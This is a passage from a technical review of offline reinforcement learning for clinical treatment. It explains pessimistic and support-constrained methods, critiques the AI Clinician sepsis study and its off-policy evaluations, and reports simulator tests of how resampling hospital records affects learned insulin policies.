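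$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a':(s',a')\in\mathcal D}Q(s',a')$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the log. In the earlier three-state example, the untried dose with a false value of 90 drops out of the maximum, and the target for the middle state returns from 85.5 to the correct 57. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the method finds the best policy that uses only logged actions, and that this policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any logged state. The proof assumes that each action always has the same result in a given state, and that the log also contains every state its actions lead to, unless the episode ends there.

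Patients do not respond identically, so the first assumption fails in a hospital. All 25 treatments in the example are in the log, so the table version excludes none of them and again picks the rare treatment that looked best by chance. Keeping to logged actions removes invented values, but noise in the remaining estimates can still make the wrong action look best.

For continuous actions, one network learns to generate actions like those in the log, another adjusts them slightly, and the learner takes the candidate with the highest estimated value. The method is imitation when there is one candidate and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning when candidates and adjustments are unlimited. In the Hopper tests and similar tasks, it always matched or beat the agent that supplied the data. It also clearly beat a demonstrator that acted at random 30% of the time and whose other actions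 were also noisy. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* introduced a version for discrete actions. Killian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied that version to the 25 sepsis doses in *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*.

*Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* uses a count instead of asking only whether an action appears. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, set a minimum number of records $N_{\min}$ and require

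$$\pi(a\mid s)=\beta(a\mid s)\quad\text{whenever } N(s,a)<N_{\min}$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of records of the action in that state. The remaining probability goes to the well-recorded action with the highest estimate. If $\mathcal B$ is the set of actions with too few records in $s'$, the training target is

$$y=r+\gamma\Big[\sum_{a'\in\mathcal B}\beta(a'\mid s')Q(s',a')+\Big(\sum_{a'\notin\mathcal B}\beta(a'\mid s')\Big)\max_{a'\notin\mathcal B}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

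An inflated value for a rare action can still enter the target, but only with the small weight the behaviour policy gives it. With $N_{\min}=20$, the method copies the doctors exactly in the 25-treatment example, because only one treatment has enough records. It therefore saves 49.1% of patients, fewer than the 50% it would save by always giving the common treatment.

The method guarantees that, with high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the behaviour policy. This assumes that the behaviour policy produced the log and that the analyst knows that policy. A looser version lets the learner lower the probability of a rarely recorded action but never raise it. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) calls the original "safety-proven" and the looser version "empirically-improved", because the looser one did better in most tests but has no proof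 of safety.

*Implicit Q-learning* never evaluates an unlogged action during training. It learns a separate value $V(s)$ for each state and uses the target $y=r+\gamma V(s')$. To fit $V$, it looks at the difference $u=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ for logged actions and minimises the average of

$$L_\tau(u)=\begin{cases}\tau u^2 & \text{if } u\ge 0\\(1-\tau)u^2 & \text{if } u<0\end{cases}$$

With τ = 0.5, $V(s)$ is the average value of the logged actions. As τ approaches 1, $V(s)$ approaches the value of the best logged action. If doctors chose a treatment with a value of 60 for 80% of patients and one with a value of 90 for the rest, $V$ is 66 at τ = 0.5 and about 81 at τ = 0.9. A policy network then imitates the logged actions, giving more weight to those whose value is above $V$.

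This method relies on the log containing good actions for each state. Like batch-constrained Q-learning, it does nothing to avoid overrating an action because the four patients who received it happened to do well. Its training values come only from logged actions, but the final policy is a network that can give some probability to other actions in unfamiliar states.

### Methods that lower estimates or penalise drift

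*Conservative Q-learning* leaves every action available but lowers the values of actions that the learner likes more than the log does. In the common form that Murphy describes, it minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\,Q(s,a)\Big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

where $y$ is the usual Q-learning target. The first term pushes down high values in general, the second pushes the values of logged actions back up, and the third is the ordinary fitting error.

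For a one-step problem in a single state, setting the derivative to zero shows how large the penalty is:

$$Q(a)=\hat r(a)-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{p(a)}{\beta(a)}-1\right),\qquad p(a)=\frac{e^{Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(a')}}$$

Suppose one rare treatment in the hospital has a perfect record and the others show about 40% survival. With α = 0.1, the rare treatment's value falls from 1.00 to about 0.30 and the common treatment's rises to 0.55, so the common treatment ranks higher. With α = 0.01, the rare treatment still ranks higher, at 0.91 against 0.50. The method therefore relies on an α large enough to outweigh the errors. The penalty depends on an action's *share* of the log, so ten times as many records of every treatment would leave the penalty unchanged unless the analyst lowered α.

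When the method stores values in a table, the value of an unlogged action falls without limit because no logged data raises it, which effectively excludes the action. In a neural network, unlogged actions share parameters with logged ones, and this can keep their values high, so the method discourages unsupported actions but doesn't rule them out.

A *KL penalty* acts on the policy directly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give the objective as

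$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)Q(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\beta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

and the solution is

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\beta(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

Luo and colleagues point out that this keeps the policy within the support of β, since an action with zero probability under β still has zero probability under the policy. That is correct if the analyst knows β exactly, but a hospital analyst has to fit β with a model, and such models usually give some small probability even to actions no doctor ever took.

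A small probability is often enough. Suppose the fitted model gives the usual treatment a probability of 0.999 and some other dose 0.001, and the learner values them at 60 and 90. With λ = 3, the new policy chooses the other dose 96% of the time. The divergence in that state is 6.4, but if only 1% of states are like this and the policy copies the doctors elsewhere, the average is 0.064. A small average divergence is therefore compatible with a complete change of treatment for a minority of patients. (A chi-squared penalty, which some work on language models uses, grows much faster in such cases.)

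Some methods instead reward the policy for keeping the logged actions likely, by adding the average of $\ln\pi(a\mid s)$ over the log to the objective. This term doesn't exclude unlogged actions, even when the analyst knows β exactly. A policy that gives half its probability to an unlogged action and otherwise copies the doctors lowers the average by only ln 2, or about 0.69, compared with copying them exactly.

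### Margins that nobody can check

The proofs hold only if the margin exceeds the error. When states and actions fit in a table, an analyst can calculate such a margin by counting how often each pair appears in the data. This doesn't work for a network that takes 47 continuous features, because almost no inputs repeat exactly.

One substitute is to train several networks and subtract a penalty when their estimates differ. Another is to learn a model of how states change and reduce the reward wherever the model's predictions seem uncertain. Murphy notes that the guarantee for the second approach requires the uncertainty measure to be an "error oracle", meaning that it is never smaller than the model's true error. Nobody can verify this for actions without data. Similar estimates from several networks don't prove that the error is small, because networks trained in the same way on the same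 log can make the same mistake. In the two-state example from Fujimoto and colleagues, any number of learners that averaged the records in the same way would arrive at the same false value of 5.26.

Even where counts exist, the proven bounds are usually too loose to use. For problems with many steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues give a bound that grows like

$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5N}}$$

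where $S$ is the number of states. With the 750 patient clusters, roughly 250,000 decisions and γ = 0.95 from the sepsis data, and a coefficient of 2, this comes to about 139 before constants and logarithms. Rewards in this analysis lie between 0 and 1, so no policy's value can exceed 20.

Laroche and colleagues face the same problem in a world of 25 squares and four actions. Their formula for $N_{\min}$ requires about 8 million records of each action in each square to limit the loss to 0.1 with 95% confidence. In their experiments, they used thresholds of 5 to 20 records.

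In practice, the methods often work with far less caution than the proofs require. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 logs from a policy that scored 0.4, where the best possible score was 0.6. Ordinary learning improved on 0.4 on average, but it fairly often produced terrible policies because it relied on estimates for actions with only one or two records. The looser version of their method averaged above 0.4 even in its worst 1% of runs. These results are good evidence that counting records helps, but they don't guarantee that a threshold of 10 will work on another problem.

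Each method also has a setting to choose, whether the threshold, α, τ or λ. In a simulator, researchers can run the policies and keep the setting that works. A hospital would have to choose by off-policy evaluation, which is least reliable for the policies that differ most from what doctors did. The range of settings that work can be narrow. Laroche and colleagues tested a rival method that subtracts a penalty for rarely recorded actions. It worked very well on average with a penalty weight of 0.003, but at 0.002 or below it behaved like ordinary learning, and at 0.004 or above it was too cautious to reach the goal.

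### When caution removes the benefit

Another method in those experiments chose the policy with the best worst-case value. This policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most records and the value estimates were reliable. It never reached the goal, so it received no reward.

A less extreme outcome is a policy that merely reproduces the old one. Wanjari reports that implicit Q-learning on sepsis records ended up close to plain imitation of the doctors. A hospital would then gain nothing over current practice from using a more complicated method. When the old policy is poor, a cautious method can even do worse than ordinary learning. Laroche and colleagues found this with their own method on small logs from randomly generated problems where the old policy was only slightly better than random.

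Imitation can be the better choice when the log comes from experts. Rashidinejad and colleagues show that if the best action makes up more than half the log in a one-state problem, picking the most common action has an error that shrinks exponentially with the number of records. The error bound for pessimism shrinks only as one over the square root of that number, and no single penalty setting is optimal for both expert logs and more mixed ones. But they prove that with two or more states and one-step decisions, pessimism adapts to either kind of log, even when the kind isn't known in advance.

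One reply to the objection that these methods are too cautious is to measure caution against current practice. A learner that falls back on the doctors' choice where evidence is thin can still improve treatment where evidence is plentiful, while a learner that maximises its worst case may do neither. Murphy also describes *calibrated Q-learning*, which modifies the conservative penalty so that it doesn't become too pessimistic. This is meant to make later learning in the real environment more efficient, so it helps most where the learner can eventually try its actions.

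None of these adjustments adds evidence about a rarely used treatment. If a drug is excellent but doctors hardly use it, a well-designed pessimistic learner will not recommend it until someone collects more data.

### Confident errors from confounding

The margins so far cover sampling error, which shrinks as records accumulate, but more records do not reduce confounding. In the earlier example, a helpful drug looked harmful because doctors gave it mostly to severe cases. Survival in the log was 49% with the drug and 70% without it.

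Suppose the log has 10,000 patients in each group. At δ = 0.05 the penalty is about one point, so the lower bounds on survival are 48% with the drug and 69% without it. The pessimistic learner therefore stops giving the drug. But survival would be 62.5% if everybody received the drug and 55% if nobody did, so the 69% lower bound is 14 points above the true value.

This example violates an assumption that Jin and colleagues call *compliance*. Given the recorded state and action, the reward and the next state must follow the same probabilities in the log as in the real problem. Their theorem holds for almost any way the doctors choose actions, but not if they rely on unrecorded facts that also affect the outcome. An analyst could widen the margins to allow for such facts, but here the margin for withholding the drug would have to be at least 15 points, and nothing in the log would suggest that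 number.

Support constraints fail here too, because both options have thousands of records, so the constraints allow either. A strong penalty for departing from the doctors' choices would limit the damage, but even perfect imitation would not match their results. The doctors save 59.5% of patients because they can see who is severely ill, while a policy that gives the drug equally often without knowing severity saves 58.75%.

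## Retrospective studies of hospital records

The best-known policy learned from hospital records is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors for sepsis. Critics challenged it within months, and many later studies reused its patients and dose categories. This work has repeatedly produced policies that recommend too little treatment and survival estimates that are implausibly good. Unsupported actions explain some of these results, while confounding and the evaluation method explain others.

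### How the AI Clinician works

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used two American databases. MIMIC-III, from a Boston teaching hospital, supplied 17,083 admissions, and the eICU Research Institute database (eRI) supplied 79,073 from 128 intensive-care units. The researchers trained policies on 80% of the MIMIC-III patients, used the other 20% to choose among those policies, and kept eRI for the final test.

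They described each patient by 48 variables in four-hour intervals and used a clustering algorithm to sort the intervals into 750 states. They used the same 25 dose combinations as the earlier sepsis example, and the same reward of +100 for survival or −100 for death. Survival meant being alive after 90 days in MIMIC-III and leaving hospital alive in eRI, which lacks 90-day data. The discount factor was 0.99.

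Komorowski and colleagues then counted how often each dose in each state led to each other state, and used these frequencies as probabilities. They dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so the policy could only recommend doses that doctors had given fairly often in that state. They found the best policy under these probabilities using policy iteration, an algorithm that computes a policy's value, switches to better actions and repeats until no switch helps.

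They also excluded patients whose doctors had apparently withdrawn treatment. These patients had received vasopressors, were off them when data collection ended, and died within the next 24 hours. Doctors who stop a drug because they consider it futile are no longer trying to maximise survival, so training on their decisions could make the policy worse.

The evaluation used self-normalised importance weighting. It tested a softened version of the policy, which takes the recommended dose 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% among the other 24, so that patients who received a different dose would not be dropped. But one disagreement still makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than agreement on an equally common dose would, so the estimate depends mostly on patients whose treatment matched the recommendations throughout.

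The researchers built 500 models and kept the one whose policy had the highest 95% lower bound on estimated value. On eRI, that policy's median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid than doctors gave and more vasopressor, which patients would have received 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave doses close to the recommended ones.

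A value of 84.5 is remarkably high. If stays last about 14 intervals, the doctors' 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of eRI patients who died in hospital. The same conversion gives a mortality of about 2% for the AI policy, or about 8% without discounting. The policy would therefore have to cut deaths by at least half just by changing the doses of two familiar treatments. Komorowski and colleagues note that all attempts over the previous 10–15 years to develop treatments that reduce sepsis mortality had failed.

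Wighton went further in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, a publicity article from Imperial College London, reporting that the system's decisions matched or beat the doctors' 98% of the time. That figure can only describe estimated values, because the records contain no outcomes for treatments a patient did not receive.

### Warning signs in a similar group of patients

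Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's five authors, ran the same kind of analysis on their own selection of MIMIC-III patients to look for ways it could mislead, and they found several.

The policies Gottesman and colleagues learned tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the highest organ-failure scores. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the logged treatments had low values. The log had no comparable untreated patients. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that the algorithm chose a rarely or never tried option over treatments with known bad results, which is extrapolation in the sense used here.

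A different fault appeared when the researchers let the algorithm choose only whether to ventilate a patient. It chose ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did, because it identified patients who needed more care and ventilation was the only treatment it could give them. The overuse disappeared when the researchers added fluids and vasopressors to its options.

The evaluation was also flawed because it relied on only 25 of the 3,855 test patients, and those 25 had unusually short stays. One of the weighted estimates ranked a policy of never giving treatment above all the others, including the doctors'.

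Suppose half the patients are mildly ill, get no drugs, and survive 90% of the time. The other half are severely ill, always get drugs, and survive 50% of the time. Overall, 70% survive. An estimate for the no-treatment policy can use only untreated patients, who are all mildly ill, so it comes out at 90%. If nearly every severe patient would die without treatment, the true figure is about 45%. If doctors had left one severe patient in 20 untreated, those patients would each get a weight of 20 and the estimate would be right on average. Without such patients, the estimate stays at about 90% even with a larger log. Gottesman and colleagues describe this as selection bias, but the weights can't correct it because the log has no support for leaving severe patients untreated.

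The fitted outcome model was even more optimistic. With a discount factor of 0.95 and stays of 13 intervals, a policy under which nobody dies is worth about 51. The model's estimates for the learned policy were around 50 and went as high as about 70, which would require both zero mortality and stays about half as long. The likely cause is that the algorithm chose the doses with the best noisy estimates in the training data, and a model built from the same data then evaluated those doses. A doubly robust estimate, which uses this model, also rated the learned policy above the doctors. The learned policy no longer scored higher when Gottesman and colleagues used weighting without the model.

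They also tested the argument that mortality is lowest when doctors' doses match the recommendations. Researchers usually support this argument with a U-shaped plot of mortality against the gap between the given and recommended doses. Mortality was lowest at a gap of zero for the learned policy, but also for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable.

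Confounding explains the no-treatment curve. If the recommended dose is always zero, the gap is the dose the patient received, and sicker patients receive more. The other curves look the same because of how the researchers grouped the doses. Most doses are small and a few are very large, so the typical dose in every group except the highest is close to zero on the scale of the chart. Unless a policy recommends the highest dose, the gap is again roughly the dose given. The curve is therefore almost useless for judging the quality of the recommendations, although Komorowski and colleagues had used one as evidence for the AI Clinician.

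The recommendations were also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues sorted the patients' measurements into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated this four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies matched the original on only 26% of treatment choices, and on only 14% when the researchers used 200 clusters. Some of these differences may be between doses that work equally well, but a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on where the clustering happened to start.

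### Jeter's criticism and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, first pointed to a chart in the original paper showing that, in most of the 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy. They then tried to rebuild the system with one-hour intervals, using 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. In this sicker group, 40% of patients died, while the estimated value of the best learned policy implied about 30% mortality. Yet that policy recommended no treatment for one patient for hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the usual minimum target.

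Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that this was a different model trained on different patients. They are right that it reveals little about the original model. Because everyone in the group received both drugs, the data leave out the decision whether to start them, which is one of the hardest in practice. The example patient is also weak evidence. The patient's doctors had themselves allowed very low blood pressure to continue for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors, which suggests unusual circumstances.

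Their answer on unsupported actions is also fairly good. They had removed rare actions before learning the policy, and in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians had chosen the dose it recommended. The AI Clinician therefore avoided the worst form of extrapolation, which is recommending something no doctor has tried.

But 5% is a low threshold when there are 25 doses, because an even spread would give each one 4%. In the remaining 237 states, nearly a third of the total, clinicians had chosen the recommended dose less than 5% of the time. The 13,666 training patients provide an average of about 260 decisions per state, so 5% is about 13 records. Requiring at least five records therefore reduces the problem of selection among noisy estimates but doesn't remove it.

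Jeter and colleagues had also asked for evidence that the table of transition probabilities fits the data. In reply, Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and the average record length was 14.51 intervals, compared with 14.42. This match is weak evidence, because a table of observed frequencies is almost certain to reproduce the averages of the data it was built from. The simulation also followed the doctors' choices, so it did not test the predictions for the doses that the AI Clinician would change.

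The reply is weakest on the no-drug policy. Komorowski and colleagues attribute that policy's high value to the estimator discarding every patient who received a drug and keeping only the healthiest. They argue that this does not affect the AI policy, which recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. Their argument answers the suspicion that the AI Clinician scored well by withholding treatment. But whatever a policy recommends, the estimator relies on patients whose treatment matched it throughout, and such patients are rare and unusual.

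In the original paper, patients received close to the recommended amount of fluid about 36% of the time. At that rate, if each choice were independent, fewer than one in a million 14-interval records would match the recommendations throughout. Real matches are more common because a dose category is wider than the tolerance behind the 36% and because agreement is probably higher for stable patients. But higher agreement for stable patients would also make the matching patients less representative. The reply does not resolve this criticism, which undermines the main result. The method that produced 84.5 also rated giving no treatment above the doctors' treatment.

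Importance weights do not depend on outcomes, so a patient who received the recommended doses and died counts as much as one who received them and survived. Jeter and colleagues are wrong on this point when they write that the evaluation gives the most weight to actions that matched the doctors' and led to good outcomes. The bias comes from differences between matching patients and the rest that the recorded state does not capture, and from severe cases with no match.

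Several other objections are unrelated to extrapolation. Jeter and colleagues wanted the reward to include blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that improving such short-term measures has sometimes worsened survival in trials, which is a good reason to be careful with them. The four-hour intervals are harder to defend. Blood pressure can collapse and recover after a vasopressor within one interval, so the record seems to show a drug given to a patient with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is coarse.

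Jeter and colleagues also noticed that the curves for fluids differed between databases. In MIMIC-III, patients who received 1.2 litres less than recommended died at nearly twice the usual rate, while in eRI the same shortfall made no difference. Komorowski and colleagues cite the smaller MIMIC-III test group and uncertainty about how much fluid is best. Since confounding can produce curves of almost any shape, neither curve is good evidence about fluids. Komorowski and colleagues also note in their reply that the charts average the gap over a stay, so a patient who got a litre too much and later a litre too little counts as a perfect match.

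Both sides agreed the system was not ready for patients. Komorowski and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept that needs prospective testing, a much weaker claim than the one in the publicity.

### Random doses as a test of the evaluation

A random policy has no medical knowledge, so if it appears to beat doctors, something is wrong with the estimate. Luo and colleagues applied this check by comparing ten policies on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. They used nine measures, 13 patient groups, three definitions of the reward and five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations.

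Five of the policies were naive, such as giving random doses, no drugs or the maximum dose to everybody. One imitated the doctors, and four came from reinforcement learning. The table shows two of the value estimates for the whole test group, with a reward based on an early-warning score for deterioration. Values closer to zero are better. The doctors' observed result was −4.39.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
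|---|---|---|
| Naive policy labelled "weight" | −3.78 | −0.30 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Imitation of the doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Alternating doses | −4.58 | −0.54 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |

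Neither column of estimates is a sound basis for choosing a treatment policy. Importance sampling ranks random doses above the doctors and above three of the four reinforcement learning methods. Its top policy is a naive one whose choices almost never matched the doctors'. The doubly robust estimate is worse, because it places all ten policies far above the doctors and ranks giving every patient the maximum dose of everything second.

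Batch-constrained Q-learning and the no-drug policy have nearly the same results in both columns, and their doses differ from the doctors' by similar amounts, so the constrained method probably learned to recommend no drugs most of the time. That choice has plenty of support in the data, since most intervals involve no vasopressor, but it does little for the patients who need one.

The best policy also depended on the reward. The deep Q-network won most often when the reward used the early-warning score, and conservative Q-learning won most often when it used survival alone. When the reward was based on organ-failure scores, every reinforcement learning method won less often than plain imitation.

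Luo and colleagues trace some of this variation to the model of the doctors' behaviour. An importance weight divides by the estimated probability of the doctor's choice, so errors in small probabilities matter most, and that is where the model's errors were largest. If a choice has a true probability of 2% and the model estimates 1%, that step's ratio doubles. When they recalibrated the probabilities, a standard repair, the largest weights became even larger. The value model also made its largest errors where its estimates were high, under two of the three rewards.

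They do see promise in some groups. Among patients whose risk was falling quickly but erratically, conservative Q-learning scored −1.90, imitation −3.01 and the doctors −3.41. However, random doses scored −3.14 in the same group, again better than the doctors, so the estimate fails the same check. With 12 subgroups and several measures, chance alone would also produce some large apparent improvements.

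Some evaluations fail less badly. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) compared a learned sepsis policy with random, always-high and always-low doses on MIMIC-III, and the learned policy consistently scored highest. Passing this check is necessary but proves little, because an estimate can rank random doses last and still be wrong about whether a learned policy beats the doctors, which is a much closer comparison.

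In close comparisons, whether one policy looks clearly better than another can depend entirely on the estimator. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) compared always giving intravenous treatment with never giving it, using estimated organ-failure totals, where lower is better. One method gave 66.29 for always treating and 67.15 for never treating, with heavily overlapping confidence intervals. A method that allows for hidden actions gave 62.10 and 68.63, with intervals far apart, so only the second analysis clearly favours treatment. *Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU*, a thesis, used importance weighting and a fitted value model to compare imitation with two cautious learning methods. All three produced clinically plausible policies, but the evaluation could not establish which was best because the results varied substantially and the intervals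 overlapped.

### Undertreatment without missing data

Gottesman and colleagues attributed undertreatment to the lack of untreated severe cases. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) also found a tendency toward undertreatment in a system that could not recommend unobserved actions. They used 21,189 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III and marked unobserved actions separately instead of giving them a value.

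In their account, the bias arises when one state contains both sicker and healthier patients. The healthier ones get less treatment and survive more often, so the algorithm recommends less treatment for everyone in that state. This confounding can happen even when the database contains the information that separates the patients, if the clustering discards it.

More untreated severe cases would help with missing support, but this problem calls for states that separate patients whom doctors treat differently. Liu and colleagues gave more weight to the features most strongly related to treatment, diagnosis and outcome, then formed 200 states. Under this grouping, patients with and without septic shock who shared a state had received more similar vasopressor doses, which suggests that the new states captured more of what the doctors were responding to.

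Some bias probably remained. Even with the improved states, the estimated value of giving almost no treatment was not significantly different from that of the doctors' policy. The model also rated 69.9% of the doctors' decisions worse than its own recommendation, with 99% confidence. Liu and colleagues obtained that confidence by resampling patients, which measures sampling noise but cannot detect a bias present in every sample. They acknowledge this, and add that doctors with better information than the model may get better results than the estimated value of their decisions suggests.

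A policy may undertreat severe patients because the records contain few cases of the dose it recommends, or because they contain many cases but mix different kinds of patients. Counting how often doctors chose that dose for patients in the same state helps to tell these apart. A low count suggests extrapolation or noise, while a high count suggests confounding or a badly chosen reward.

### Checks for confounding

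Medical statisticians often check whether treatment groups are balanced before they trust a comparison. Suppose doctors treat 800 of 1,000 severe patients and 200 of 1,000 mild ones. An analyst weights each patient by one over the probability of the treatment they received, so a treated severe patient counts 1.25 times and a treated mild patient five times. After weighting, the treated and untreated groups each represent 1,000 severe and 1,000 mild patients. If the weighted groups still differ, the estimated treatment probabilities are wrong.

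Spear, Pope and Sebire applied this test to the sepsis problem in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), with the usual 25 dose combinations and up to 18 intervals. They compared patients who received different sequences of doses, and multiplied the treatment probabilities over the steps, as importance weighting does. A feature passed if the standardised difference between groups stayed below 0.25 in every interval, or if weighting at least improved the balance.

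This test is very noisy because there are so many possible sequences. By the fourth interval there are 25⁴, or 390,625, many times the number of patients. The groups' variances had already diverged by then, and restricting the treatment to five fluid levels delayed the divergence by only one interval. Spear and colleagues conclude that either the sepsis studies carry a high risk of bias or the existing balance measures cannot assess them. Either way, they argue, researchers have no grounds for calling the results statistically robust.

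A good result would not have ruled out confounding either. Spear and colleagues present balance as a necessary condition for a valid comparison, but they also call the test one for hidden confounding, which overstates what it can detect. For a single decision, correctly fitted probabilities balance every recorded feature even when doctors also respond to something unrecorded. A patient's appearance, for instance, could influence both treatment and survival without affecting the balance of blood pressure or lactate.

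Withdrawal of care may be one such hidden factor. Komorowski and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose treatment was withdrawn, but their rule, based on the timing of vasopressors and death, may miss some of these patients and exclude others whose doctors were still trying to save them.

Researchers can also test a model on new patients. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) applied two sepsis models to MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database, without retraining them. The gap between the models widened on the new data. In one audit, the sensitivity score was 0.10 for one model and 0.01 for the other. The study attributes the worse score to reliance on correlations with past treatment. It also cites work that found similar problems when researchers moved a model from one intensive-care setting to another. These tests can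 reveal fragile recommendations, but they do not measure whether the more stable model would save more patients.

The problem also arises outside sepsis. The title of Rhee's study of drug choices for Korean stroke patients, discussed earlier for its tiny effective sample size, describes the study's apparent gains as confounding masquerading as improvement. Those records involved only two decisions per patient, so shortening the sequence does not solve the problem.

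### What old records cannot show

Old records cannot show what would have happened to patients under treatments they did not receive. If a policy gives 20% of patients a treatment that nobody has tried, and 60% of the others survive, then overall survival lies somewhere between 48% and 68%. If 55% survive under the doctors' own decisions, the policy may be better or worse. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (2026) proposes reporting intervals for unsupported actions, so that readers can see which comparisons the data can settle. These intervals will often be too wide to rank two policies, which readers could not tell from a single number.

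A second database does not supply the missing outcomes either. Testing on the 79,073 eRI patients was a good way to check whether the AI Clinician's result depended on one hospital or on a lucky choice among 500 models. But if doctors in both databases respond to the same unrecorded signs of severity, the same false benefit will appear in both.

Retrospective tests can also give a policy information that it would lack in use. Hospital databases file a laboratory result under the time when staff took the sample, so the AI Clinician had access to some results before the doctors could have seen them. Only bedside tests can show whether doctors would follow the recommendations, and how they would adjust other treatments if they did.

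The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* therefore recommends treating most outputs of these systems as hypotheses. The AI Clinician's recommendation of earlier, low-dose vasopressors is a reasonable hypothesis. In their reply to Jeter, Komorowski and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which early vasopressor treatment improved the control of shock. The trial supports the general strategy, but it did not test the AI Clinician's individual doses or show that they would reduce deaths.

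## Simulated patients with known outcomes

A simulator is a program that computes how a patient responds to any treatment, including treatments that no doctor in the log gave. Unlike a hospital, researchers with a simulator can have a stand-in doctor treat simulated patients, train a policy on the resulting log alone, forecast the policy's results from that log, and then run the policy to check the forecast. They can also change one part of the procedure at a time, which separates causes that occur together in hospital records.

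The value of the exercise depends on where the simulator gets its outcomes for rare treatments. A simulator built from physiology calculates them from equations, but when a simulator is estimated from hospital records, its developers have to invent them.

### Insulin for 30 virtual patients

Most medical studies convert hospital decisions made at irregular times into fixed intervals before training, as the AI Clinician did with its four-hour steps. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) found such conversions in 43 of the 50 studies it reviewed, and tested how they affect the learned policies. The tests used the UVA/Padova simulator, a model of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies for insulin-dosing algorithms.

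The 30 virtual patients were ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. Frost and colleagues used 18 for training, six for validation and six for the final test. A policy sets the insulin infusion rate based on the patient's glucose, the current rate, the time of day and recent carbohydrate intake. Each episode runs in ten-minute steps for 48 hours, but ends early with a large penalty if glucose becomes dangerously low or high. Each decision lasts for a random period between ten minutes and two hours, to imitate the irregular timing of hospital care.

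The stand-in doctor was an agent that had learned by trial and error in the simulator. Frost and colleagues used one that reached only 70–80% of the agent's best performance, so that a good learner could improve on it. Its log has 10 million steps, or about 190 patient-years of treatment. They made one version of the log with the true decision times, one that treats every ten-minute step as a new decision, and others that average everything over two or four hours. On each version they trained plain imitation, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning, with 50 runs per combination.

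When trained on the unprocessed log, both Q-learning methods clearly outperformed the stand-in doctor. When the log was converted to four-hour intervals, all three methods did worse than the stand-in doctor, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the unprocessed log. Performance fell less with two-hour intervals, and less still with ten-minute intervals. Among policies trained on converted logs, only those from implicit Q-learning with ten-minute intervals beat the stand-in doctor, and by a modest margin.

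The ten-minute log makes a single two-hour infusion look like twelve separate decisions, even though none of its measurements are false. A policy trained on it is optimized as if it could correct a dose every ten minutes, so it may choose one that does harm if it stays in force for two hours. These policies also did worse than expected when they could decide every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that making twelve decisions instead of one gives a policy more chances to make a mistake and reach a state that the log doesn't cover.

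### Why the forecast missed the fault

Both Q-learning methods are designed to stay close to the logged actions, but this helps little when the log is misleading. Frost and colleagues paired the average dose in each interval with the average glucose from the interval before. Suppose a patient's glucose averages an acceptable 8 mmol/L between noon and 4 pm, then reaches 14 at 5 pm, and a nurse soon increases the insulin. In the converted log, the nurse increases insulin at a glucose of 8, and glucose then rises. A learner could infer that extra insulin raises glucose, even though the glucose rose first.

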